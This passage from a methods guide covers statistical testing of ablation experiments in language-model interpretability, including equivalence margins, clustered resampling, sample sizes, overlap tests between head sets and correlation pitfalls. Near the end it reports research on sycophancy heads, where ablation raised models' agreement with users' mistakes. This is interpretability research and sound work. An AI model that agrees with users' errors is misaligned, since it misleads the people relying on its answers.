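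Researchers need to justify the margin because ablation research has no convention for it. Drug regulators, by contrast, require the 90% interval for the ratio of the two drugs' measurements to lie between 0.80 and 1.25. Tomek and colleagues suggest deriving the margin from the explanation under test. If muscle would have to become more acidic by 0.3 pH units to explain a loss of force, a study that rules out changes above 0.1 has ruled out acidity as a sufficient explanation. A researcher who suspects that B suppresses X could likewise base the margin on how large a gain the suspected mechanism should produce, or set it at a fraction of the own effects. In the example, the margin of 0.10 is a little over a quarter of the smaller own effect.

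The researcher has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because a small change in it can reverse the conclusion. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ten pairs of language models that route tokens through their sub-networks in different ways. Five pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in loss, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03. If nobody set a margin in advance, the researcher can still report which effects the data exclude. In the example, the data exclude gains in X above about 0.08. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports its null results this way and notes that such limits do not declare equivalence.

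An effect can be both reliable and negligible. For example, a gain of 0.04 with a standard error of 0.01 is clearly above zero but well within a margin of 0.10. If the researcher chose that margin in advance, they should conclude that the ablation improves the behaviour, but by too little to support a claim of opposition.

An average near zero can also result from large changes that cancel. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared two compressed versions of a model on 1,000 mathematics problems. Their accuracy differed by 0.58 percentage points, but 9.1% of answers went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. Ablating B might similarly help on half the X prompts and hurt on the rest. Publishing the distribution of changes across prompts along with the average would reveal this.

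### Prompts, templates and models

The standard error of 0.03 depends on comparing each prompt's readout before and after ablation. Suppose the readout has a standard deviation of 1.5 nats across prompts, and its values before and after ablation have a correlation of 0.92. The change then has a standard deviation of only 0.6 nats, because most of the variation comes from some prompts being harder than others, with or without the ablation. With 400 prompts, the standard error is $0.6/\sqrt{400} = 0.03$. If the researcher compared the two averages as though they came from different prompts, the standard error would be 0.106, and the gain of 0.12 in Y would no longer be significant.

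This calculation also treats the prompts as independent, which they seldom are. Researchers often write a few templates, such as "The capital of ... is", and fill each with many names. Prompts from one template tend to respond alike, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated prompts. On a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 0.44 when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he accounted for their grouping by passage.

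For groups of equal size, the standard error grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + (g-1)\rho}$$

where $g$ is the number of prompts per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between the changes in two prompts from the same template. If the 400 prompts came from 20 templates with $\rho = 0.2$, the factor would be 2.2, and the standard error would be 0.066 instead of 0.03. The 95% interval for the gain in Y would run from −0.01 to +0.25, leaving the example without firm evidence of opposition.

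A clustered bootstrap handles the grouping without a formula:

1. Draw 20 templates at random from the 20, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the prompts of each drawn template, along with their readouts from every run.
3. Calculate the four effects from these prompts.
4. Repeat 10,000 times. The middle 90% of the values for an effect form its 90% interval.

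Drawing whole templates keeps each template's similar prompts together, and using the same draw for every run keeps the results paired. If the X and Y prompts share material, such as the same list of countries, the researcher should draw it jointly for both. Kaplan similarly resampled whole questions, from a set of 30 with six paraphrases each, instead of treating the 180 versions as independent. With only a few templates, the interval is often too narrow. The Python library *evalci* (2026) provides paired and clustered comparisons for ordinary model evaluations, and the same methods suit ablations.

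How far the result generalizes depends on whether the researcher resamples prompts or templates. Resampling prompts supports a claim about new prompts from the same templates, while resampling templates supports a claim about other wordings of the task. Quirke used 25 prompts per task with fixed templates and says that other templates remain untested.

Neither kind of resampling supports a claim about other models. In Wang's experiments, removing the five induction heads reduced GPT-2's copying ability by 60.8%, but removing the corresponding heads reduced it by 4.7% in GPT-2-medium and 3.6% in GPT-2-large. Testing GPT-2 on more prompts could not have predicted this difference. Retraining the same design can also change the results. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, two versions of one model trained from different random starting points differed significantly in loss.

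Testing a claim about language models in general therefore means counting each model as one observation. If a cross effect is positive in all of three independent models, a sign test gives p = 0.125, and getting below 0.05 takes five out of five. Models from one family share much of their design and training data, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent models.

### How many prompts a small effect needs

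Cross effects are often much smaller than own effects, so they determine the size of the experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect with a two-sided test at 5%, the researcher needs a standard error no larger than the effect divided by 2.8, the multiple that *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* uses. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the change across independent prompts and $\delta$ is the true effect, the number of prompts is

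$$n = \left(\frac{2.8\,s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

For an equivalence test, Singh gives a similar formula that assumes the true effect is zero, with the margin in place of $\delta$ and 2.49 in place of 2.8. But 2.49 gives each of the two one-sided tests an 80% chance of passing, so the chance that both pass is only 60%. Raising that chance to 80% requires a multiplier of 2.93, which increases the required number of items by nearly 40%. Singh's example with the mathematics problems would need about 3,780 items to establish equivalence within two percentage points, instead of the published 2,730.

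With $s = 0.6$, as in the invented example, the requirements are:

| Size of the effect or margin (nats) | Prompts to detect an effect of this size | Prompts to show that a true effect of zero lies within this margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | about 280 | about 310 |
| 0.05 | about 1,130 | about 1,230 |
| 0.03 | about 3,140 | about 3,430 |

Halving the effect or the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. The example's 400 prompts were enough to detect the gain of 0.12 in Y but gave little chance of detecting a gain of 0.03 in X. Showing equivalence also takes many more prompts as the true effect approaches the margin. If the true gain in X were 0.03, the researcher would need about 450 prompts to show that it is below 0.10, but about 5,600 to show that it is below 0.05.

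These figures are for independent prompts. With 20 templates and $\rho = 0.2$, the standard error cannot fall below 0.06, however many names the researcher puts into each template, so detecting a small cross effect requires more templates.

### Screening many pairs of behaviours

Testing 20 behaviours for opposition means examining 190 pairs. The intersection-union test needs no correction within a pair, but each pair adds another chance of a false positive. At the 5% level, up to 9 or 10 pairs could pass by chance.

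The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings among the pairs that pass. The researcher uses each pair's largest p-value as its result and sorts the 190 results from smallest to largest. To hold the expected share at 5%, the researcher compares the result at rank $k$ with $0.05k/190$, finds the largest $k$ whose result is within this limit, and accepts that pair and every pair with a lower rank number. The limit is 0.00026 for the smallest p-value and 0.0026 for the tenth smallest. Quirke applies this correction separately to each group of related tests. The procedure can fail under some kinds of dependence between tests, and pairs that share a behaviour are not independent. The stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli version allows for any dependence.

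Screening also requires more random controls. With 999 random sets, no p-value can be below 0.001, so a single opposed pair could never pass the corrected threshold, however strong its effects. Passing would take about 3,800 sets. It takes less compute to screen all the pairs with a few controls, choose the most promising pairs, and run the full test on them with fresh prompts. The correction then has to cover only those pairs.

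## Testing whether two sets overlap less than chance

Many papers report how few components sets A and B have in common. Two small sets in a large network usually share few or no components by chance, so researchers need to calculate the expected overlap before claiming that A and B share fewer components than chance would predict.

### Measuring the overlap

The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the shared components divided by all those in either set:

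$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Sets with no shared members score 0, and identical sets score 1. Two sets of 30 heads with five in common score 5/55, or 0.09.

The index can be misleading when the sets differ in size. If A has 30 heads and B contains all of them plus 270 others, the index is only 0.1, although A lies entirely inside B. Reporting the overlap as a share of the smaller set, here 100%, avoids this problem. The index also depends on how much of the network the sets cover. Two sets that each contain a random half of the network have an index of about 0.33, while two random sets of 30 heads out of 1,024 average about 0.015. An index of 0.1 would therefore be well below chance for the large sets but well above chance for the small ones.

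It is easier to test the number of shared components. If a researcher draws both sets at random from $N$ components, each member of B has a probability of $|A|/N$ of belonging to A, so the expected overlap is

$$E = \frac{|A|\,|B|}{N}$$

The probability of sharing exactly $k$ components follows the hypergeometric distribution:

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{|A|}{k}\binom{N-|A|}{|B|-k}}{\binom{N}{|B|}}$$

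To test whether two sets overlap less than chance, the researcher adds up the probabilities of the observed overlap and every smaller one (the lower tail). The test for more overlap than chance uses the upper tail instead, which includes the observed overlap and every larger one.

Most published tests use the upper tail because they are meant to show that components are shared. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) gives the calculation for sets of ten components. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) applies it to the heads that handle conflicts between remembered facts and the prompt, and reports that these heads overlap far more than chance before and after a model learns to follow instructions.

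Avoidance has to be tested with the lower-tail p-value, because a large upper-tail p-value is not evidence of it. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for attention heads whose removal makes a model talk like a person with aphasia. In one model with 336 heads, two of the resulting sets had 43 and 55 members and shared four, compared with 7.0 expected by chance. The upper-tail p-value was 0.95. Subtracting it from 1 gives 0.05, which looks like borderline evidence of avoidance but is only the probability of sharing three or fewer. The lower-tail p-value also includes the probability of sharing exactly four, which brings it to 0.13.

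### Small sets cannot reveal avoidance

Suppose a model has 1,024 heads, and A and B each contain 30. Two random sets of this size would share about 0.9 heads on average, and would share none about 40% of the time. Since the overlap can't be smaller than zero, the experiment could not have produced evidence of avoidance in any network. The table shows how this changes for larger sets.

| Heads in each set | Expected overlap | Probability of sharing none | Largest overlap that is significantly below chance (p < 0.05) |
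|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.9 | 40% | None |
| 54 | 2.8 | 4.9% | 0 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 0.002% | 4 |
| 200 | 39.1 | Negligible | 30 |

For sets that are small relative to the network, the probability of sharing nothing by chance is roughly $e^{-E}$, where $E$ is the expected overlap. This probability falls to 0.05 when $E$ is about 3. To reach that level, each set needs 54 heads in a model with 1,024 heads, or 20 in GPT-2 small, which has 144.

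Complete avoidance becomes detectable at these sizes, but detecting partial avoidance requires larger sets. If two sets of 100 heads averaged 4.9 shared heads, half what chance predicts, the researcher would see four or fewer a little under half the time.

The test can also have too little power when the sets are unequal in size. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, *Language Impairment* reports sets of 9 and 244 heads with no head in common. Random sets of these sizes share 1.8 heads on average, but they share none 13% of the time.

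Some selection rules make it impossible to detect overlap below chance. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) selects the top $\sqrt{N}$ of $N$ heads for each behaviour, so two random sets of that size would share about one head on average, whatever the value of $N$. This works well for finding shared heads, which is Pandey's purpose. But such random sets share no heads about a third of the time, so even an overlap of zero would not show that two behaviours share fewer heads than expected by chance.

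### Which components could have been selected

The hypergeometric test assumes that every component was equally likely to enter each set. But the components behind a behaviour often cluster in a few layers, which can reverse the test's conclusion. Suppose the model has 32 layers of 32 heads, and each set contains 30 heads, six in each of five layers, with no heads shared between the sets. The table compares these sets with random sets that have the same number of heads in each layer.

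| Where the sets lie | Expected overlap | Probability of sharing none |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere (layers ignored) | 0.9 | 40% |
| The same five layers | 5.6 | 0.1% |
| Five layers each, with one layer in common | 1.1 | 25% |
| Different layers | 0 | 100% |

When both sets lie in the same five layers, they are drawn from the same 160 heads, and having none in common is strong evidence that they overlap less than chance would predict. Sets in different layers cannot share a head, so depth alone explains why they don't overlap.

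Ignoring layers can also create false evidence of avoidance. Two sets of 100 heads in opposite halves of the network would share none, and the ordinary hypergeometric test would give p = 0.00002. The two behaviours' components do lie at different depths, which is worth reporting, but this doesn't show whether the sets overlap less than chance within a layer.

A layer-stratified permutation test takes depth into account:

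1. Count the components that A and B share.
2. Leave B as it is. In each layer, replace A's members with the same number of components drawn at random from that layer.
3. Count the shared components again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times. Calculate the Monte Carlo p-value as for random ablations, counting the draws with an overlap no larger than the observed one.

Pandey ran a test of this kind for the upper tail, to check whether clustering in the same layers could alone explain the shared heads. The overlap stayed significant at p < 0.0001 in all eight models.

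The same problem arises outside language models. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) deals with methods for locating the short stretch of DNA where a protein binds. For one protein, the overlap expected by chance was 3.9% when the stretch could lie anywhere in the tested window, and 7.0% after accounting for how such stretches tend to lie near the middle.

Some components are more likely to be selected for reasons other than their layer. If most heads in a model do almost nothing, including them in $N$ makes the expected overlap too small and can hide avoidance. The 160 heads in the example could equally be the only active ones, scattered across all layers. A researcher can exclude inactive components, but should identify them using behaviours other than X and Y. If the researcher went as far as counting only the heads in A or B, two disjoint sets of 30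 would give a pool of 60. The expected overlap would be 15 heads, so any two such sets would appear to show extreme avoidance.

Some heads matter for many behaviours, which raises the overlap even between unrelated ones. Pandey compared the heads that matter for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistake, with those that matter for detecting false statements. In the models with 12 or more shared heads, the overlap was usually at least 12 times the chance level. Unrelated tasks, such as judging sentiment or topic, still overlapped at 4 to 7 times the chance level. Two behaviours could therefore share fewer heads than unrelated behaviours usually do and still overlap more than random sets. Publishing the overlap for several unrelated pairs helps, but "below chance" should refer only to the comparison with random sets.

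### Ties, cut-offs and unstable sets

Tied scores can produce overlap that doesn't reflect the network. Suppose only ten heads have any measured effect on each behaviour, and all the others score zero. A program that selects 30 heads must fill the other 20 places from the tied heads, and if it does so in layer order, it will pick many of the same heads for both behaviours. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found this problem when comparing two versions of a model trained to write steps of mathematical proofs. The top ten heads of the two versions overlapped heavily when the program used a fixed rule for ties, but the overlap fell sharply when it broke ties at random. A researcher can break ties at random many times and average the results, or drop the tied heads from both the sets and the pool.

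The cut-off can matter just as much. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) compared two published methods for finding the heads that attend to the relevant part of a picture. In a model whose language part has 1,152 heads, the two top-20 lists shared only two heads, but the top-100 lists shared 38. Kadir and Sonntag call the top-20 lists near-disjoint, but even these shared about six times as many heads as chance predicts.

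A researcher should therefore choose one cut-off in advance and report the overlap at several others. If the cut-off was chosen after seeing the results, the test has to allow for that choice. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), four heads that mattered in ablations all ranked in the top 38 of 192 on a score for copying text. The probability of this happening by chance was 0.0013. To allow for the choice among three cut-offs and three kinds of score, the researchers shuffled the scores 10,000 times and took the best result each time. This raised the p-value to 0.013.

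Finally, selecting A twice from different prompts may give different components. A researcher can measure this by splitting the discovery prompts in half and selecting A separately from each half. The overlap between the two versions is the most that A could be expected to share with another set. If two versions of a 30-head set share only 12 heads, an overlap of six with B is half of that maximum, even though it is only a fifth of the set.

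Kadir and Sonntag report that lists of the top 100 heads from two halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 heads. Changing the pictures left a median of 84 in common, while changing the part of the text from which they measured attention left 49. Because the lists from the two halves were so similar, they could attribute the lower figures to the changes rather than to noise.

Pandey's lists were less stable in Llama-3.3-70B, a large Meta model. Selecting the heads again with a second set of questions reproduced 61 of the 72 sycophancy heads and 57 of the 72 heads for false statements. The two behaviours shared 51 heads, which is close to the maximum overlap that could be expected given this instability.

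Random errors in selecting components pull the overlap towards the chance level. They can make two identical sets look nearly disjoint, but they do not push the overlap below chance.

### What "near-disjoint" and "below chance" require

"Near-disjoint" is a description, so it needs no significance test. A researcher can use it if the sets share only a small fraction of their members at several cut-offs, each set stays much the same when selected again, and the selection rule did not force the sets apart. The sizes of both sets and the number of shared components should appear beside the term.

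"Below chance" requires a significant result on a lower-tail test, with a cut-off chosen in advance and random comparison sets matched by layer and drawn from the same pool of eligible components. Two sets of 30 heads with none in common are near-disjoint, but they do not overlap less than chance if their members could be any of 1,024 heads. Under the same assumption, two sets of 200 that share 28 heads do overlap less than chance, even though 14% of each set's members are shared, too many to call the sets near-disjoint.

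Neither finding establishes opposition, because disjoint sets can have any kind of cross effect, as the toy networks showed. A list of members also omits the direction of each component's effect, and comparing directions requires correlating signed effects. Three studies from 2026 show how poorly overlap can reflect function in real models.

### Low overlap with the same function

In the larger of Jiang and Zhang's Mamba-2 models, two sets of 254 heads each support line-break prediction almost equally. One set contains "specialists", which respond to the start of a text but not to the other kinds of token tested. The other contains the most active heads. The sets share 13 heads, and two random sets of this size, drawn from the model's 5,120 heads, would share 12.6 on average. The sets are nearly disjoint, but there is no sign that they overlap less than chance.

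A smaller model with 3,072 heads is a more striking case. The two sets have 251 heads each and share 11, where chance predicts 20.5 (lower-tail p ≈ 0.01). Yet removing the specialists raised the loss on line breaks by 3.92 nats, and removing the most active heads raised it by 8.50. Two sets can therefore overlap significantly less than chance under the ordinary hypergeometric test and still support the same behaviour.

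The test does not account for which layer each head is in, so a difference in depth between the two sets could explain the low overlap. The selection rule may also have contributed, because a head that responds strongly to both line breaks and the start of a text can be among the most active heads but cannot be a specialist.

Jiang and Zhang also checked whether the few shared heads were responsible for the effects of both sets. They removed only the shared heads, and then each set minus the shared heads. The table shows how much more each removal raised the loss on line breaks than removing random sets of the same size.

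| Heads removed | Smaller model (nats) | Larger model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| All specialists | +1.76 | +6.79 |
| All of the most active heads | +8.24 | +7.34 |
| Shared heads only | +1.21 | +3.40 |
| Specialists without the shared heads | −1.29 | +6.58 |
| Most active heads without the shared heads | +3.53 | +1.68 |

In the larger model, ablating only the unshared heads of either set still did more harm than ablating random heads, so two groups of 241 heads with no members in common supported the same behaviour. In the smaller model, ablating only the unshared specialists did less harm than ablating random heads. The specialist set's effect therefore depended on the 11 shared heads, although they made up only 4% of the set. This check takes just three more ablations and is worth running for any claim that two sets are near-disjoint.

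### High overlap with different functions

*Language Impairment* reports the reverse pattern. In Broca's aphasia, speech is halting and lacks grammatical words, while in Wernicke's aphasia it is fluent but largely empty of meaning. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of patients and healthy speakers, then asked language models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich. They removed heads until the classifier gave the target type of aphasia a probability above 50%, then restored any heads they had not needed to remove.

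Thirteen combinations of model and task had both a Broca set and a Wernicke set. Across these 13 pairs of sets, the total overlap was 517 heads, compared with 165 expected by chance. Some of this overlap came from ties, because heads with no measurable effect stayed in layer order in both rankings. Without the heads that were tied in both rankings, the overlap was 383 heads, compared with 156 expected by chance. The overlap was significant at p < 0.01 in nine of the 13 pairs.

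These overlapping sets produced different impairments on the task used to find them. On other prompts, the Broca and Wernicke sets still damaged the models' language, but they produced their intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers. Much of the overlap may therefore reflect heads that matter for language in general.

The researchers compared the sets of heads they had found for the same type of aphasia on the two tasks. Seven pairs of sets had heads in common, and in five of them the overlap was significantly above chance. Removing only the shared heads did not produce the target impairment in any of the seven pairs, on either task.

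Pandey's study separates overlap from function in another way, by scoring heads on how much their output changed between paired prompts. It used three contrasts: a user asserting a wrong or a right answer, a false or a true statement, and agreement or disagreement with an opinion that has no factual answer. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, four heads ranked in the top 15 for all three contrasts, about 51 times the 0.08 expected by chance. Across five models, this ratio ranged from 51 to 1,755.

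However, the shared heads carried different information about opinions than about facts. Pandey measured the cosine between the directions of the changes in the residual stream, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine between the opinion direction and the direction for factual correctness was between −0.14 and 0.14 in every model tested. Setting the shared heads to zero had small and inconsistent effects on opinions. Gemma-2-2B leaned slightly more towards agreement than it did with random heads set to zero, while Llama-3.3-70B agreed 6.5 percentage points less often than before.

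Sycophancy and the detection of false statements share 13 of their top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B, but they responded very differently to ablation. Setting the 13 shared heads to zero raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while the model's accuracy at judging statements only moved from 69% to 70%.

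## Testing whether effects on the two behaviours are anti-correlated

A researcher can ablate each component on its own and plot the resulting change in X against the change in Y. If components that support X tend to work against Y, the two changes are negatively correlated across components.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, drew an early plot of this kind. They removed each attention head in turn from a translation model and from a BERT model they had trained to judge how two sentences relate. For each model, they compared the effects on two test sets for the same task and found a correlation above 0.5. A positive correlation makes sense because both test sets measure the same ability, whereas opposition between components should produce a negative correlation.

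### Reading the plot

Each quadrant of the plot corresponds to a different role:

| Change in X when ablated | Change in Y when ablated | Role of the component |
|---|---|---|
| − | − | Supports both behaviours |
| − | + | Supports X and works against Y |
| + | − | Supports Y and works against X |
| + | + | Works against both |

Points in the two middle rows do not by themselves establish anti-correlation. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in every model tested, about half of the heads or neurons raised the target measure and the other half lowered it. If the same were true of X and Y, and the direction of a component's effect on X were unrelated to the direction of its effect on Y, about half of all components would land in the middle rows by chance.

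The Pearson correlation measures whether the two effects vary together. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the effects of ablating component $i$, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages over all components, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

The Spearman correlation applies Pearson's formula to ranks. Both correlations are worth reporting, because a few components with very large effects can dominate Pearson's, while Spearman's gives the ordering of hundreds of negligible effects as much weight as the ordering of the large ones.

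The correlation can be negative even when no component has opposite effects on the two behaviours, because the formula uses deviations from the average. For example, three components with the effects (−3, −1), (−2, −2) and (−1, −3) have a correlation of −1, yet all three support both behaviours. A claim of anti-correlated effects therefore also requires components in the middle rows of the table whose effects are clearly larger than noise.

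Two sets that barely overlap usually give a correlation close to zero. The table shows three invented networks of 1,000 components each. Ablating a component that supports a behaviour lowers that behaviour by 1, and ablating a component outside the two sets has no effect.

| Network | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| 50 components support only X, and 50 others support only Y | −0.05 |
| 100 components support only X, and 100 others support only Y | −0.11 |
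| 50 support X and 50 others support Y; ablating any of them also raises the other behaviour by 0.5 | −0.82 |

In the first two networks, all the points lie on the axes, most of them at the origin. The correlation is slightly negative only because no component belongs to both sets, so it repeats the result of the overlap test. In the third network, the sets are just as disjoint as in the first, but the correlation is strong because the components have cross effects.

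### How real opposition can disappear

Some components matter for almost everything the model does, and removing them harms X and Y together. This pushes the correlation up. Imagine that each effect is the sum of a general part, which is the same for both behaviours, and a specific part, and that the specific parts have a correlation of −0.6. If the general part varies across components as much as each specific part does, and independently of them, the observed correlation is

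$$\frac{1 - 0.6}{1 + 1} = +0.2$$

General factors can be strong in real models. *Mechanistic Insights into Functional Sparsity in Multimodal LLMs via CoRe Heads* (2026) compared how active each head was on different tasks involving images and text, and found rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.92 between tasks. These correlations measure activity rather than the effects of ablation, but heads that are active on every task are obvious candidates for causing general damage when ablated.

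To remove the general part, the researcher can also measure each component's effect on neutral tasks, $G$, and calculate a partial correlation:

$$r_{XY \cdot G} = \frac{r_{XY} - r_{XG}\, r_{YG}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{XG}^2)(1 - r_{YG}^2)}}$$

If $G$ measured general damage perfectly in the example, its correlation with each effect would be 0.71, and the formula would recover −0.6. If half of the variance in $G$ were noise, those correlations would be 0.5, and the formula would give only −0.07. Averaging $G$ over several neutral tasks reduces its noise and so makes the correction more complete.

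Noise in the effects themselves shrinks the correlation towards zero. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance across components that reflects real differences rather than error. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) gives the standard formula for attenuation, as statisticians call this shrinkage. With $\rho_X$ and $\rho_Y$ for the two reliabilities,

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\rho_X \, \rho_Y}$$

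A true correlation of −0.6, measured with a reliability of 0.5 on both sides, therefore appears as −0.3. To estimate the reliabilities, the researcher can split the prompts:

1. Divide the prompts for X into two random halves, and estimate every component's effect on X separately in each half.
2. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of effects, $r_{\text{half}}$.
3. Each half has more noise than the full set, so convert the result with the Spearman–Brown formula, $\rho_X = 2r_{\text{half}}/(1 + r_{\text{half}})$. A correlation of 0.33 between halves becomes a reliability of 0.5.
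4. Repeat this over many random splits and average the results, as *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes for brain recordings.
5. Do the same for Y, and divide the observed correlation by $\sqrt{\rho_X \rho_Y}$.

If the prompts come from templates, the researcher should keep all prompts from the same template in the same half. Otherwise both halves share the templates' peculiarities, and the reliability looks too high.

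Reliability determines how to interpret a correlation near zero. *The Illusion of Robustness* measured how irrelevant text in the prompt changed models' accuracy on each question of a benchmark. These changes had a reliability of at least 0.75 in all eight models, yet the correlations between models were near zero. Noise alone could not explain this, because at that reliability a true correlation of −0.6 would appear as −0.45 or stronger.

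The effects of interventions on single heads can be much noisier. Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, removed one direction from each head's output and measured the change in loss on two separate batches of 64 documents. The correlation between the batches was 0.80 in GPT-2 but only 0.42 in Pythia-160M and 0.53 in Pythia-410M. Huang's whole-head ablations on copying prompts, however, gave nearly the same ranking on both halves of the data, so each experiment needs its own measurement of reliability. Basavaraj and Kumar propose calling an effect "unresolvable" when the correlation between halves is below 0.3. In that case, a small correlation with another measure doesn't show whether the two are related.

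It is easy to overcorrect a correlation for measurement noise. In Pythia-160M, Basavaraj and Kumar found a correlation of 0.149 between each head's effect and a property of its output. They averaged both measures over two batches but corrected for noise using the reliabilities of single batches, which raised the correlation to 0.231. Using the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the reliabilities of the two-batch averages would have given about 0.19. They describe their adjusted figure as a diagnostic, not an estimate of the true correlation.

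The correction also adds no evidence. Dividing −0.3 by 0.5 doubles both the correlation and the width of its confidence interval, so a nonsignificant result stays nonsignificant. When the reliabilities are low, the corrected value can fall below −1. The raw correlation should always appear beside the corrected one.

The unstable roles that Nam and colleagues found suggest that a head's effect can depend on which other heads are active. Splitting the prompts also doesn't detect this kind of instability, because the effects of single ablations may be reliable across prompts and still describe only what each head does when all the others are intact.

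### How opposition can appear where there is none

**Selecting on either score.** Researchers often plot only the components that matter for at least one behaviour. This can make independent scores look negatively correlated, an effect known as Berkson's paradox. Suppose 1,000 components have independent scores for behaviours X and Y. The lists of the top 5% for each behaviour contain 50 components each and share two or three by chance, so about 97 components are on at least one list. Among these, any component missing from the X list must be on the Y list. The correlation between membership of the two lists is therefore about −0.95 among the selected components, although it is zero across all 1,000. If the scores follow normal distributions, the correlation between the scores is about −0.68 among the selected components.

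If gains and losses are equally common, selecting components by the absolute size of their effects instead leaves the signed effects uncorrelated but makes their sizes anti-correlated. A plot of "importance for X" against "importance for Y" will then slope downwards solely because of the selection.

Keeping only high-scoring pairs can change a correlation substantially. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) scored pairs of heads in GPT-2 small with two measures of how closely the heads' weights are related. For one type of connection, the rank correlation between the measures was 0.885 over all pairs but −0.251 among pairs in the top 3% on either measure. They conclude that the measures behave differently at high scores. That may be true, but selecting pairs this way lowers the correlation even when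 it isn't, so the negative figure is weak evidence for their conclusion.

Selecting only components with a large effect on both behaviours can exaggerate a correlation. In Wang's smallest model, eight heads qualified as writers or cancellers in both families of rules, and their published effects on the two families have a correlation of 0.98. This is good evidence that those eight heads keep the same roles in both families, but it does not describe the model's other heads, because the selection excluded every head with a negligible effect on either family.

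The remedy is to include all components, or a pool chosen by their effects on other behaviours.

Some studies use difference scores, which measure how much more each component does for one behaviour than for the other. If the score for X is $x - y$ and the score for Y is $y - x$, their correlation is exactly −1 in every network. Using a difference for only one of the two scores still biases the result. When $x$ and $y$ are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between $x - y$ and $y$ is −0.71. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) likewise plots its memory heads and in-context heads on a single relative scale, so a head that scores higher for one answer must score lower for the other.

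The same problem arises in a weaker form when researchers subtract each component's average over several tasks. The resulting scores add up to zero for every component, so a high score on one task forces lower scores elsewhere. With $k$ tasks and independent, equally variable effects, the correlation between any two tasks becomes

$$-\frac{1}{k-1}$$

This correlation is −1 for two tasks, −0.25 for five and −0.11 for ten. *CASS* (2026), a method for merging models, scores each head's contribution to a task relative to the head's average over all tasks. A negative score therefore means that the head contributes less than usual, which doesn't show that it works against the task. The heads with the highest scores overlapped little for many pairs of tasks, but measuring contributions relative to the average would reduce the overlap in any case. The scores are suitable for choosing specialised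 heads for merging, but testing for opposition requires the original effects.

**Using the same prompts for both effects.** An unusual sample of prompts can distort both effects at once. On prompts where a remembered fact conflicts with the text, a sample that overstates a head's support for the remembered answer is likely to overstate its suppression of the copied one. If the errors in the two effects have a correlation of $r_{\text{error}}$, then

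$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\rho_X \rho_Y} + r_{\text{error}} \sqrt{(1 - \rho_X)(1 - \rho_Y)}$$

If the true effects are uncorrelated, both measures have a reliability of 0.5, and their errors correlate at −0.8, the observed correlation is −0.4. Correcting for attenuation would double this to −0.8.

To avoid this, the researcher can estimate the effects on X from one half of the prompts and the effects on Y from the other half, so that the errors are independent. The correction for attenuation then has to use $r_{\text{half}}$ without the Spearman–Brown step, because each effect is estimated from only half the prompts. Splitting the prompts does not help when the readouts are coupled, as with the probabilities of two competing answers, because the true effects are then linked too.

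### Significance, size and dependence between components

In a model with 1,024 heads, a correlation of −0.06 is close to the conventional threshold for significance (p = 0.055, two-sided), yet it explains only 0.4% of the variance ($r^2$). In a model with 350,000 neurons, a correlation of −0.0033 comes about as close. The second invented network's correlation of −0.11 would easily pass the threshold, even though its components don't oppose each other. The researcher should therefore decide in advance how strong a correlation would matter.

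These thresholds also assume that components are independent observations. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) points out that heads in the same layer share their inputs, so treating each head as independent makes results look more significant than they are. Depth can also create a correlation by itself. If ablating heads in the first half of a network lowers X by 1 on average and leaves Y alone, and the second half does the reverse, the overall correlation can be −0.5 while the correlation within every layer is zero. (This happens when the effects within a layer have a standard deviation of 0.5.)

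A within-layer permutation test removes the influence of depth:

1. Subtract each layer's average effect from the effects of its components, separately for X and Y, and calculate the correlation.
2. Leave the effects on X in place, and shuffle the effects on Y among the components of each layer.
3. Calculate the correlation again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times, and count how often the shuffled correlation is at least as negative as the observed one.

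A pattern found across layers may not hold within a single layer. In *Borrowed Geometry*, the heads that mattered most in ablations across six layers tended to have high copying scores. Within one of those layers, on another task, removing heads with higher copying scores tended to do less harm, with a rank correlation of 0.37. The change of task may account for part of the difference.

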